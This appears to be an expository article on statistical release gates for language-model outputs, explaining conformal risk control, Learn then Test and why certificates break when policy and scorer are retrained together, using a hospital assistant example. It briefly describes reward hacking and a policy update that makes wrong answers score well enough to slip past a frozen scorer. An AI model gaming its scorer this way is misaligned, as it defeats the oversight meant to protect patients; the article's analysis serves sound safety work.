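# Why tests on a model's released outputs fail to certify risk when the scorer is updated along with the policy

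## The release gate and what a test on a frozen scorer guarantees

A release gate is a rule that decides which of a language model's outputs reach users. Organisations use one when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, as it may in a clinic or a law office. The gate relies on a scorer, which gives each output a number indicating how far to trust it, with lower numbers meaning more trust. Only outputs that score at or below a threshold are released. From a few thousand checked outputs, statisticians can certify that the released ones fail at most, say, 5% of the time, and can limit the chance that the certificate is wrong.

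The usual proofs assume that the model and its scorer are fixed. Some operators keep training a model after deployment on data from its use, and the same training step may change the scorer. A certificate then describes the earlier model and scorer, and the standard theory doesn't establish how much it guarantees about the updated pair.

### One round of the loop

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imagined regional hospital that runs its own assistant for clinical questions. The model is a variant of Med42-8B, a medical language model, fine-tuned on cases from the hospital's patient records. The hospital updates it every week with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. The training uses reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.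 Here a program looks for faulty dosages, contraindications and guideline citations.

The hospital has signed an agreement under which at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail that check. The limit applies at all times to this hospital's own answers. Rules on where patient data may go forbid the hospital from pooling its data with other hospitals. It also cannot wait for a quarterly average, because an early cluster of failures already breaches the agreement.

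One round, number t, runs as follows.

1. A prompt X_t arrives, for instance a doctor's question about a drug.
2. The policy π_t generates an output Y_t. "Policy" means the model in its present state, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a prompt.
3. The scorer, or score map, S_t gives the prompt and output a number. Lower means more trusted.
4. The gate compares that number with a threshold q. If S_t(X_t, Y_t) ≤ q, it releases the output and A_t = 1. Otherwise it withholds the output and A_t = 0.
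5. The verifier checks the output and returns a verdict: V_t = 1 for a pass, V_t = 0 for a failure.
6. The prompt, output and verdict go into the training data, and a training step may turn π_t into π_{t+1} and S_t into S_{t+1}.

A joint update is a step that changes both the policy and the scorer. In the hospital, most rounds change neither, and the weekly LoRA run changes both. Other systems make a joint update after every batch.

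Steps 4 and 5 put the release decision before the verdict. The gate is useful when the verdict is late or expensive because it depends on a reference answer, a pharmacist's review or a slow second model. If a program can check every answer quickly and without outside information, the gate is superfluous, since one can run the check first and release only what passes. Khosravi and Huo's algorithm makes the release decision before the verdict, runs the verifier on withheld outputs too, and allows outputs to be queued for checking in batches. In their timing test on mathematics problems, verification takes 59 microseconds, but it compares the answer with a reference solution, which a new patient's question does not come with.

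Everything that follows also depends on the verifier's verdicts. A harmful answer that passes the check counts as a success, and no statistical test on those verdicts will reveal it.

### Two ways of counting failures

The hospital's agreement concerns selective risk, the failure rate among released outputs only. After T rounds, with N_T outputs released, it is

(number of released outputs that failed) / N_T = Σ A_t(1 − V_t) / N_T.

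Marginal risk counts every round, released or not. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive, the gate releases 4,000 answers, and 120 of those fail. The selective risk is 120 in 4,000, or 3%. If 1,380 of the 6,000 withheld answers also fail, the marginal risk is 1,500 in 10,000, or 15%. Some writers instead use "marginal" for the released failures as a share of all questions, which is 1.2% here. The agreement concerns only the selective risk, and neither of the other two figures determines it.

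The error rate across all problems can be far lower than the error rate among released answers. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) had language models solve mathematics problems under a hard limit on output length, with a gate that could withhold answers. They aimed to keep wrong submissions to at most 6.5% of all problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen3-8B at the shorter length limit submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems and right answers to 16.7%. The gate met its target, but about 26% of the answers it released were wrong. That is roughly five times the limit for a hospital that caps errors among released answers at 5%.

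For a fixed policy and scorer, r denotes the probability that an output fails given that the gate releases it. A certificate is a statement about r, while the formula above gives the failure rate observed in a particular stream. If r were exactly 5%, the observed rate in a long stream would exceed 5% about half the time.

### Scorers that move with the policy

A scorer can change even when no one intends to change it. In their main experiments, Khosravi and Huo sample five answers to each question, take the majority answer, and use the share of samples that agree with it as the confidence. The samples come from the policy, so a LoRA update that alters the policy also alters the confidence in the same answer to the same question. They pass the raw agreement through a calibration curve that they fit once on held-out data, so the curve stays fixed while its inputs change. In each round of their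 live experiments, they sample five or eight solutions to each of 100 new questions, then train a LoRA adapter on the solutions that the verifier accepted.

They also describe a scorer that operators would retrain on purpose, a logistic regression that predicts failure from the question's difficulty, the answer's length and the probability the policy gave that answer. Their implementation refits such a scorer every 500 rounds. The regression's weights then change along with one of its features, the policy's probability.

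A larger case is the reward model, a network that has learned to rate outputs. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards outputs with high ratings. If the reward model stays fixed for long, the policy may find outputs that earn high ratings without being correct, which researchers call reward hacking. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains the reward model inside every training step. The policy first generates a group of answers, the reward model rates them, and the policy updates. The reward model then trains on a pair of answers to the same question: one from the group that a strict rule-based checker accepted, and a corrupted version of it that an assistant model wrote to end in a wrong result. The checker suits this job because 96% of the answers it accepted in a preliminary test were right, though it recognised only 63% of all the right ones. Average accuracy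 rose by only 0.54% over the baselines for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy against the current reward model and refitting the reward model to the outputs that the new policy produces, with that policy held fixed.

Several groups go further and train the generator and the verifier together. (In this literature "verifier" means a learned judge, so it corresponds to the scorer in the loop above, not to the check that settles V_t.) An ablation in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) shows the main reason. When the learned verifier was frozen while the generator improved, the verifier's error rate rose, and the final system did worse on all five benchmarks than one with joint updates. *V1* (2026) reports a related comparison, in which one model learned to judge solutions it had just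 generated and a matching model learned to judge solutions the base model had written before training began. The model trained on fresh solutions did better on every benchmark. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a single model plays both roles and improves them in turn without any reference answers. *Sci-CoE* (2026) couples the roles most tightly. Its solving and verifying tasks share a training batch and update the same parameters, so the policy cannot be updated without changing the scorer.

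Training the scorer along with the policy is optional. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the verifier stays frozen while the generator learns to use its feedback, and the generator's success rate in the final round of feedback still rises by a third. These papers are also about training and use scores as rewards, as feedback or to pick the best of several candidates. None of them describes a gate between a model and paying customers. The reason to update the scorer still applies to such a gate, because a frozen scorer can get worse at judging a policy that changes. An operator who freezes the scorer to keep the statistics simple may therefore get less reliable scores.

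### Tests on a frozen pair

Now suppose the operator freezes both the policy and the scorer. The operator sets aside a calibration set of prompts with their outputs, scores and verdicts, none of which were used to train either one. The operator uses this set to choose a threshold, and wants to know how the gate will treat new outputs.

A guarantee about future outputs needs an assumption that links them to the calibration set, and in most of this work that assumption is exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines observations as exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any permutation of their indices. If the calibration outputs were shuffled together with one future output, an observer could do no better than chance at picking out the future one. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but answers from a model in March followed by answers from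 its retrained version in April generally are not.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), one of the two dominant methods, treats the choice of a threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The operator fixes in advance a tolerated risk α, a tolerated chance of error δ, and a list of candidate thresholds. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its risk exceeds α, and the calibration data are used to compute a p-value for it. If the null is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below any given level u is at most u. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the risk at that threshold is at most α.

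When many thresholds are tested, an unsafe one may look safe by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts only thresholds whose p-value is at most δ/m, where m is the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the data, usually from most cautious to most permissive, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. With either method, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold has a risk of at most α. The operator may then use the same data to pick the accepted threshold that releases the most answers.

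The method does not require a good model or a good scorer. With a bad scorer, it accepts few thresholds or none, and the probability that it accepts an unsafe one is still at most δ. The model must already exist, however. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) starts its formal account with a pre-trained predictor and builds everything else on top of it.

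Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, aims at an average. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. For the gate, let the loss of an output at threshold q be 1 if the gate would release it and it fails, and 0 otherwise. Lowering q can only lower this loss. With n calibration outputs, the rule is to take the largest threshold at which

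(released failures in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the unseen output as a failure. In an example from Chen and Li with 300 calibration problems and α = 6.5%, the rule lets through at most 18 wrong calibration answers, because (18 + 1)/301 is 6.31% and (19 + 1)/301 is 6.64%.

To prove this, ignoring ties, suppose the verdict on the future output were already known, and let q′ be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 outputs is at most α. The actual rule assigns the future output the maximum possible loss, so it picks a threshold no higher than q′, and the future output's loss there is no greater than its loss at q′. Because q′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 outputs, exchangeability makes the future output equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at q′ therefore equals their average loss, which is at most α. The proof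 needs exchangeability, which holds only if the same policy generated all n + 1 outputs and the same scorer rated them.

The argument also requires a loss that never rises as the gate grows stricter, and selective risk violates that condition. A stricter gate can reject good answers faster than bad ones, which raises the failure rate among those that remain. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the plain rule exceeds its target by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for stable procedures, roughly those for which leaving one data point out of the calculation hardly affects the loss on that point.

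In its usual form, conformal risk control bounds released failures as a share of all prompts. Khosravi and Huo's comparison table lists it as a method for selective risk. Chen and Li class it as marginal, which follows from the theorem, and use Learn then Test for the error among submitted answers. Of the two methods, Learn then Test is the right one for the hospital's agreement.

People who work with these methods know that a new scorer requires a new calibration. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) considered fixed-sequence testing for a system in which the scorer and the threshold together determine what the model generates. They rejected it partly because it would have required fresh calibration data for each pair of scorer and threshold, and again after any change to the scorer.

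### A certificate worked through

The simplest certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. Suppose the policy, the scorer and one threshold are fixed, and we have verdicts on n released outputs. Let L_i be 1 if output i failed and 0 if it passed. Each output fails with the same probability r, independently of the others. The gate decides how many outputs are released, so n is random, but Chen and Li show in the proof of their own certificate that, given which outputs the gate accepted, failures are still independent and equally probable. Let r̂ be the observed failure rate. A gate with r ≥ α could show a low r̂ by luck, so the certificate must bound the probability of that happening.

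**Step 1.** For any s > 0, the event r − r̂ ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(s Σ(r − L_i)) ≥ exp(snε). Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level by its mean divided by that level. So

P(r − r̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s Σ(r − L_i))].

**Step 2.** The outputs are independent, so the expectation on the right splits into a product of n factors, each equal to E[exp(s(r − L_i))].

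**Step 3.** Each r − L_i has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives E[exp(s(r − L_i))] ≤ exp(s²/8). The bound becomes exp(−snε + ns²/8).

**Step 4.** The choice s = 4ε makes this as small as possible:

P(r − r̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

**Step 5.** If r ≥ α, then r̂ can fall to α − ε only if it falls at least ε below r. The probability of that is at most exp(−2nε²). It follows that

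p = exp(−2n(α − r̂)²), for r̂ below α,

is a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the risk is α or more. When r̂ is not below α, set p = 1.

In the hospital example above, 120 of 4,000 released outputs failed, and the limit α is 5%. The observed failure rate is 3%, which is 0.02 below the limit. The exponent is 2 × 4,000 × 0.02² = 3.2, so p = exp(−3.2), or about 0.041. Since p is below δ = 0.05, the hospital can certify the gate. It could still have done so with 122 failures, but not with 123.

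The hospital's guarantee is about the test procedure. If the true risk were 5% or more, the test would issue a certificate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below 5%, a claim that would require a prior distribution over the risk. The p-value is also valid only if the hospital tests once, at a sample size that does not depend on the results so far. If the hospital recomputes it after every answer and stops the first time the test passes, it will certify bad gates more often than δ.

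Hoeffding's inequality is too conservative here. It allows for the widest spread that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, but verdicts that fail about 5% of the time vary much less. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper p-value, the smaller of two bounds, which is below four in a billion for the same 120 failures. An exact binomial calculation would still certify the gate with about 175 failures. The difference matters once there are several thresholds to choose from. With 15 candidates, the number that Khosravi and Huo use, the Bonferroni correction lowers the required p-value to 0.0033. The sharper p-value still passes easily, but Hoeffding's 0.041 is far too large. To pass under Hoeffding's inequality, a threshold with 4,000 released outputs could have at most 93 failures.

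The Hoeffding test is loose, meaning that it rejects some gates a better test would accept. It still certifies bad gates no more often than δ, so the looseness reduces the number of answers the hospital releases without reducing safety.

### On average, or with high probability

Conformal risk control and Learn then Test also differ in their guarantees. Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below α, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation is over the calibration data as well as the future output. The guarantee therefore holds on average over calibration sets, some of which give a threshold that is too permissive and others one that is too strict. An operator has only one calibration set, so the expected loss at the resulting threshold may exceed α.

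In the original experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control to limit the share of missed pixels in images of gut polyps to 10%, and tested it on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images. The average share missed was 9.87%, within the theorem's bound, but results varied across splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If they followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits ended above 10%.

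Chen and Li report the same thing for language models. The rate of wrong submissions on test problems met its target in 28 of 36 settings (nine models, two length limits, two targets). They also re-split the data 5,000 times for gates from an earlier stage of the project that had missed both of their targets, 6.5% and 10%. The gates exceeded both targets in 37.24% of the splits.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The 37% may overstate how often the underlying risk exceeds its targets, because a test set of a few hundred problems adds noise, and an observed rate can overshoot when the risk does not. It may also understate how often a target is missed, because it counts only splits where both targets failed at once. Even so, an operator who reads "controlled at 6.5%" as "my rate will be under 6.5%" will often be wrong.

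Learn then Test gives the guarantee that the hospital needs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the gate that the operator chose has a risk of at most α. Khosravi and Huo argue that a guarantee on average risk would not be enough, because the agreement binds one hospital and there is no population of hospitals across which good calibration draws could offset a bad one.

The stronger guarantee is harder to obtain. Chen and Li tried to certify the error among submitted answers in 72 configurations for each of two problem sets. They obtained 49 certificates on DAPO, which had also supplied the training problems, and three on Omni-MATH, all at the loosest target of 30%. Every certified gate then met its target on the test problems. They count the DAPO result as retrospective because they cannot show that they fixed the list of thresholds independently of those data. Part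 of the difficulty is that a certificate requires many accepted answers. With ten thresholds, a 10% target and δ = 0.1, a gate needs at least 44, even if all of them are right. For the hospital, with one threshold, a 5% target and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59.

### The claim that a post-hoc test is invalid

An operator whose model keeps training might still try to use these tests post hoc. In a post-hoc test, the operator leaves the training loop alone, logs the released outputs and their verdicts, runs a test on the log afterwards, and applies the result to future outputs. The hospital, for example, would compute p = 0.041 from its 4,000 logged answers and keep relying on that certificate while the weekly updates continue.

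Khosravi and Huo call this design "invalid, not merely loose". A loose test, such as one based on Hoeffding's inequality, is more conservative than necessary but still keeps the chance of certifying a gate whose risk exceeds α to at most δ. With an invalid test, that chance can exceed δ, and a longer log or a sharper inequality will not fix this.

Their argument takes up one short paragraph, and the theorems in the paper concern the method that they propose as a replacement. The paragraph contains both a diagnosis of what goes wrong and a condition that any valid test must meet. The condition uses the notion of a filtration, the growing record of what is known after each round. Write F_{t−1} for everything known before round t. A quantity is predictable if F_{t−1} already fixes it, so that it cannot depend on round t's verdict. Laid out in order, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument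 runs:

1. A post-hoc test examines outputs that earlier policies generated and earlier score maps let through, and it bounds the failure rate of outputs that arise in that way.
2. Every gradient step or LoRA update changes the policy and the score map together.
3. These changes alter the probability that an output fails given that the gate releases it.
4. Later outputs therefore follow a different probability distribution from the one that the test examined.
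5. A guarantee for one distribution does not transfer to another.
6. So the result of the test does not certify the outputs of later rounds.
7. A valid certificate requires a test statistic that is predictable with respect to F_{t−1}, the same record that drives the optimiser.

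## What an update to policy and scorer does to the tested claim

Suppose the hospital tested its gate correctly. All 4,000 released answers came from one policy π_0 and one scorer S_0, nobody had trained on them, and the test passed. The certificate then covers r(π_0, S_0), the risk of that pair. On Monday the weekly training run installs π_1 and S_1. The certificate is still true, because r(π_0, S_0) has not changed, but the answers doctors now receive fail with probability r(π_1, S_1).

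A longer log would only give a more precise estimate of r(π_0, S_0). The update may well have lowered the risk, as training is meant to do, but the old test can't show whether it did.

### Three updates to the same gate

In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, 120 of the 4,000 released answers and 1,380 of the 6,000 withheld answers were failures. We treat these observed rates as the true ones.

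Suppose the first update changes only the policy, and the scorer is a frozen reward model. On 200 questions, the old policy gave wrong answers that scored too low to be released. After training, the policy's answers to these questions are still wrong, but they read better and score high enough to pass the gate. The gate now releases 4,200 answers, of which 320 fail, so the selective risk rises from 3% to 7.6%. The failure rate over all questions stays at 15% because those 200 answers were already wrong.

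A change in the scorer alone can do more damage. Suppose the policy is unchanged and the new scorer still releases 4,000 answers but replaces half of them. The 2,000 it keeps fail 3% of the time, as before. The 2,000 it adds, which the old scorer withheld, fail 15% of the time. The total is 60 + 300 = 360 failures in 4,000, a selective risk of 9%. The release rate stays at 40% and the overall accuracy at 85%, so someone who monitored only those two figures would miss the increase in risk.

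When the policy and scorer both change, their effects need not simply add up. Suppose the old policy answers 500 questions about children's doses correctly and the new policy answers them incorrectly. If the old scorer withholds answers to these questions and the new scorer releases them, wrong answers are released only when both are updated.

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 120 of 4,000 fail (3.0%) | 120 of 4,500 fail (2.7%) |
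| New policy | 120 of 4,000 fail (3.0%) | 620 of 4,500 fail (13.8%) |

Each change is harmless by itself, so a hospital that tested them separately would approve both. The two changes can easily happen together. If the operator refits the scorer on last week's verdicts, the scorer reflects how reliable last week's model was, but the same training run has just replaced that model.

### How far the risk can move

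A bound on the damage follows from a few lines of algebra. Let f be the probability that an output is released and fails, and g the probability that it is released and passes. The release rate is p = f + g, and the selective risk is r_0 = f/p. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Suppose the update moves the joint distribution of release and verdict by at most ε in this distance. The new values f′ and g′ then satisfy

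f′ ≤ f + ε and g′ ≥ g − ε.

The new risk f′/(f′ + g′) grows with f′ and shrinks with g′. Provided that ε is no larger than g, it follows that

r_1 ≤ (f + ε) / ((f + ε) + (g − ε)) = r_0 + ε/p.

The bound is exact in the worst case, when an update turns released passes into released failures and changes nothing else. In the policy-only example, ε is 2% and p is 40%, so the bound allows a rise of 5 points, and the actual rise was 4.6. In the scorer-only example, ε is 4.8%, so the bound allows a rise of 12 points, but the actual rise was 6.

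Because the shift is divided by p, the fraction of outputs released, the same shift can raise risk more when the gate is stricter. A shift of 1% can add 2.5 points to the risk of a gate that releases 40% of its outputs, and 20 points to the risk of one that releases 5%.

If the hospital knew that the next update had an ε of at most 0.4%, it could allow for the shift by certifying the present gate at 4% instead of 5%, and the 5% limit would still hold after the update. With 120 failures in 4,000, the gate would fail at 4% under Hoeffding's inequality (p = 0.45) but pass an exact binomial test. However, to estimate ε, the hospital would need verdicts on outputs from the new pair, which it could use to test the new pair directly.

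Operators often do restrain the policy. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. Pinsker's inequality converts this into total variation:

ε ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

If the scorer and the verifier are fixed functions of prompt and answer, the same ε bounds the shift in release and verdict. Even a divergence of 0.01 nats per answer gives ε ≤ 7.1%, which raises the bound on the risk in the hospital to 3% + 17.7%, or 20.7%. A bound of 5% would require a divergence below 0.00013 nats per answer, or about half a millionth of a nat per token for a 250-token answer.

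Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events such as released failures, so those figures are too pessimistic. Even by exact calculation, though, an update that turns 1.8% of all outputs from released passes into released failures has a divergence of just under 0.01 nats and raises the risk from 3% to 7.5%. A divergence of 0.0023 nats is enough to raise it to 5%. A penalty on divergence also doesn't cap it, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

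The penalty gives no protection against a change in the scorer. In the example where only the scorer changes, the KL divergence is exactly zero, but the risk triples. When the score is the agreement among five samples, as in Khosravi and Huo's main experiments, the relevant divergence is the joint divergence of all five, which is five times that of one sample.

### Why the old log cannot repair the certificate

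Even if only the scorer has changed, running the new scorer over the logged answers and testing again can certify a system whose true failure rate is above the limit. In the example, the hospital would find that S_1 releases 2,000 of the 4,000 logged answers and that 60 of these failed. The measured failure rate is again 3%, which an exact binomial test would easily certify at the 5% limit, but the true rate is 9%. The other half of the answers S_1 releases are ones that S_0 withheld, and nobody has checked those if the verdicts come from a pharmacist's review of released answers.

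*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) models this gap. Its system either answers a question or replies that it does not know, and users rate only the answers they get. A rated answer gives information about every threshold that would also have released it, while a withheld answer gives information only about thresholds that would also have withheld it. The algorithm draws its threshold at random each round, favouring those that have done well. A permissive draw sometimes yields a rating that a strict one would have missed, but the user has then received a doubtful answer. The guarantee applies over the long run. Released failures beyond the permitted share grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess shrinks toward zero, but the early cluster of failures that the hospital fears is still possible.

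Operators with enough resources can close the gap by also running the verifier on withheld outputs. Khosravi and Huo note that if the verifier runs only on released outputs, it produces no evidence about thresholds more permissive than the current one, so the gate can never open further. They also analyse checking a random fraction of rounds. Checking a tenth of the rounds increases their bound on the expected time to certify a threshold tenfold.

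If every logged answer has a verdict, the hospital can re-score the full log with S_1 and estimate r(π_0, S_1), provided that the log was not used to train S_1. This is enough when only the scorer changes. It gives no estimate for π_1, because π_1 wrote none of the logged answers.

Another standard repair handles covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the chance of each outcome given the input does not. Suppose released answers about doses fail 4% of the time and released answers about guidelines 2%, and the log contains equal numbers of each. If 80% of next month's released answers are about doses, the statistician gives the dose answers more weight and predicts a risk of 3.6%. The calculation is sound as long as the two failure rates stay the same.

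An update to the policy changes those rates. In all the examples above the questions stay the same, so every weight based on the question equals 1, and the reweighted estimate is still 3% when the truth is 7.6%, 9% or 13.8%. (Weights that take in the answer as well as the question are a different tool, since an operator can compute them from the two policies' probabilities.)

### Deployment that changes the data

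So far the questions have been fixed. In a real hospital they might change, because doctors who come to trust the assistant on routine matters may start asking it harder questions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such feedback. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The relevant loss is that of θ on D(θ), which the paper calls performative risk. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model does better, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

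Their main theorem states when repeated retraining reaches such a point. It needs three constants:

- s, the sensitivity: a change of size d in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most s·d in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, which limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
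- γ, the least curvature of the loss, which must be above zero (strong convexity).

One round of exact retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most sβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. If it is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining can fail to converge. In one counterexample, the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

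The losses of language models are not strongly convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not cover a LoRA run. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer to covering one by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model induces the same data when deployed at two different times, which is a harder assumption to drop for the hospital.

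A stable model does not have to be safe either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the point where performative risk is highest, even though the sensitivity, between γ/2β and γ/β, is within the range where convergence is guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, stable points lie near the points where performative risk is lowest. The two results are compatible because the bound on that distance grows with the sensitivity.

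Two later papers turn from convergence to certificates. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, treat the case where only a threshold λ moves and a higher λ is more cautious. They assume that changing λ by some amount shifts the distribution of losses by at most γ′ times that amount, again in earth mover's distance. (They write γ for this constant, which has nothing to do with curvature.) The operator starts at a threshold so cautious that the loss is zero, collects fresh data under it, and moves to the lowest λ at which

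average loss at λ on the fresh data + sampling margin + τ·(old threshold − λ) ≤ α.

The last term guards against the change that the move will cause. The operator repeats this with new data until the steps become small. If τ is at least γ′, then with probability at least 1 − δ every deployed threshold has a risk of at most α, and the final threshold's risk is below α by no more than a chosen tolerance. This holds because the sampling margin covers the error in estimating the loss on the old data, and the move to the new data adds at most γ′ times the step, which the last term covers.

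In Li and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants adjusted their features in response to the threshold, and the limit on risk was 30%. The method kept the final risk within the limit whenever τ exceeded the sensitivity, and also for some smaller values of τ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an operator has to guess the sensitivity from knowledge of the field.

The main obstacle for the hospital is that this theory assumes a fixed model. Two deployments at the same threshold must produce the same distribution of losses, and a weekly training run violates that condition. The theorem also requires a loss that never increases as the gate becomes stricter, which rules out selective risk.

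Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, let the predictor change. They study prediction sets, lists of candidate labels that should contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α, and they want this to hold at the stable predictor. Their sensitivity L caps the total variation between the data distributions induced by two predictors at L times the distance between those predictors. One of their lemmas closely resembles the ε/p bound. If an operator calibrates on data from one deployment and uses the sets under another, coverage falls by at most the total variation between the two deployments' data distributions. This bound is not divided by a release rate because coverage is calculated over all cases.

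Their transfer theorem builds on this lemma. Suppose retraining has come within distance d of the stable predictor, and the operator freezes the predictor and calibrates on fresh data from its deployment. Coverage at the stable point is then at least 1 − α − L·d.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee coverage in every environment of that sensitivity while leaving any label out of its sets, however much data it uses. The proof uses two environments that are too similar under any deployed predictor for the available sample to distinguish. At their stable points, however, the outcome is nearly always 1 in the first environment and nearly always 0 in the second. When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows like 1/(1 − L)², so it takes about four times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as much at L =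 0.9. A small error in each round moves the stable point by that error divided by 1 − L.

The threshold at 1 would be less clear-cut in practice than it looks. Doubling every distance between predictors halves L, so L depends on how those distances are scaled, and nobody has established the right scale for LoRA updates. The guarantee also covers the whole population, with no selection by a gate, and it holds at an equilibrium that a model learning from new cases every week may never reach. Both papers rely on fresh data from the version in use, and neither offers a way to apply an old log to a new version without such data.

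### Small updates over many rounds

The ε/p bound implies that a weekly LoRA run changes the risk only a little if it changes the joint distribution of release and verdict very little. A small change in the weights or scores does not guarantee this, because the gate is a step function, so a slight change in score can change whether an output is released.

Agreement among five samples can take only five values. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers have four samples in agreement and fail 15% of the time, and their calibrated score lies just above the threshold. If the operator refits the calibration curve and that score slips just below, all 2,000 go out together. The gate then releases 6,000 answers with 420 failures, and the risk is 7%. The shift in the score can be as small as one likes. (Khosravi and Huo's fixed curve avoids this particular jump.)

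The objection holds when few cases lie near the threshold. In a lending example, Mahrous and Di Pietro suppose that receiving a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ and that the density of applicants' scores never exceeds B. Moving the threshold by h then changes the data by at most λ·B·h in total variation, which goes to zero as h does.

Even truly small shifts add up. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so after T updates the risk is at most

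r_0 + (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T)/p,

where p is the release rate of the pair that the operator tested. Let each weekly update shift the distribution by 0.1%. One update can then add at most 0.25 points to the hospital's risk. Eight can use up the whole distance from 3% to 5%, and a year of them can add 13 points.

That is the worst case, in which every shift is harmful. If the shifts were independent and as likely to help as to harm, a year of steps of that size would typically add up to about 1.8 points. But training steps are not random, and an optimiser that favours high-scoring outputs may exploit the same weakness in the scorer week after week. The sum stays bounded if each round also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro rely on this shrinkage to get from a per-round error to a total of that error divided by 1 − L. Nobody has shown that joint training of a language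 model and its scorer shrinks errors in this way. Slower retraining, one of the stabilising methods that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys, makes each step smaller but may only delay reaching the same total.

There is little direct evidence on the size of these shifts. In one of their live LoRA experiments, Khosravi and Huo ran a mathematics model for eight rounds of 100 problems each, and its accuracy was 47, 56, 43, 52, 40, 52, 48 and 52%. A model of constant accuracy would vary about as much with so few problems per round, so the figures do not establish that the updates changed the failure rate. Khosravi and Huo also estimated the most permissive threshold that kept risk within the limit, and it fell after three of the seven updates. The estimated losses in pass rate near that threshold summed to about 40 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the total stays bounded,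 but seven updates cannot establish that.

One result from their other live runs favours the objector. On four further streams with LoRA updates, a threshold that Learn then Test had fixed in advance never breached its limit in 20 replications per stream. But its final failure rates were 7 to 24 points below the limits, so only a large drift could have caused a breach. Khosravi and Huo also built the replications by replaying the recorded answers in shuffled order, which mixes answers from early and late versions of the model and removes much of the drift that an old threshold would face in use.

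## Testing on outputs that have already trained the scorer

Re-scoring the hospital's log with the new scorer S_1 is a sound test only if nobody used that log to train S_1. The weekly run breaks this condition because step 6 of the loop adds every verdict to the training data. The test can then be badly wrong even if the policy and the doctors' questions don't change.

In an extreme case, S_1 is a lookup table that stores all 10,000 logged answers with their verdicts. It gives a high score to the 1,500 that failed and a low score to every other answer, including any it has not stored. On the log, the gate releases only the 8,500 answers that passed, so no released answer fails. Hoeffding's inequality then gives p = exp(−2 × 8,500 × 0.05²) = exp(−42.5), which is less than one in a billion billion. On new questions, the gate releases everything, and 15% of the answers fail. Even if the policy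 failed 60% of the time, no answer released on the log would fail.

A policy can also memorise answers. If the hospital trains π_1 on the logged answers that passed and then asks it the same questions, π_1 may reproduce those answers. Its failure rate will then be lower on the logged questions than on new ones.

### The line of the proof that fails

Step 1 of the Hoeffding proof holds for any scorer, but step 2 fails once the log has trained S_1. Step 2 splits the expected value of exp(s Σ(r − L_i)), where L_i is 1 if answer i failed, into n factors, one per released answer. This requires r to be a fixed number and the L_i to be independent. After training, both r and the choice of which answers count as released depend on every verdict in the log. All n factors then depend on S_1, so the expectation of their product is no longer the product of their expectations.

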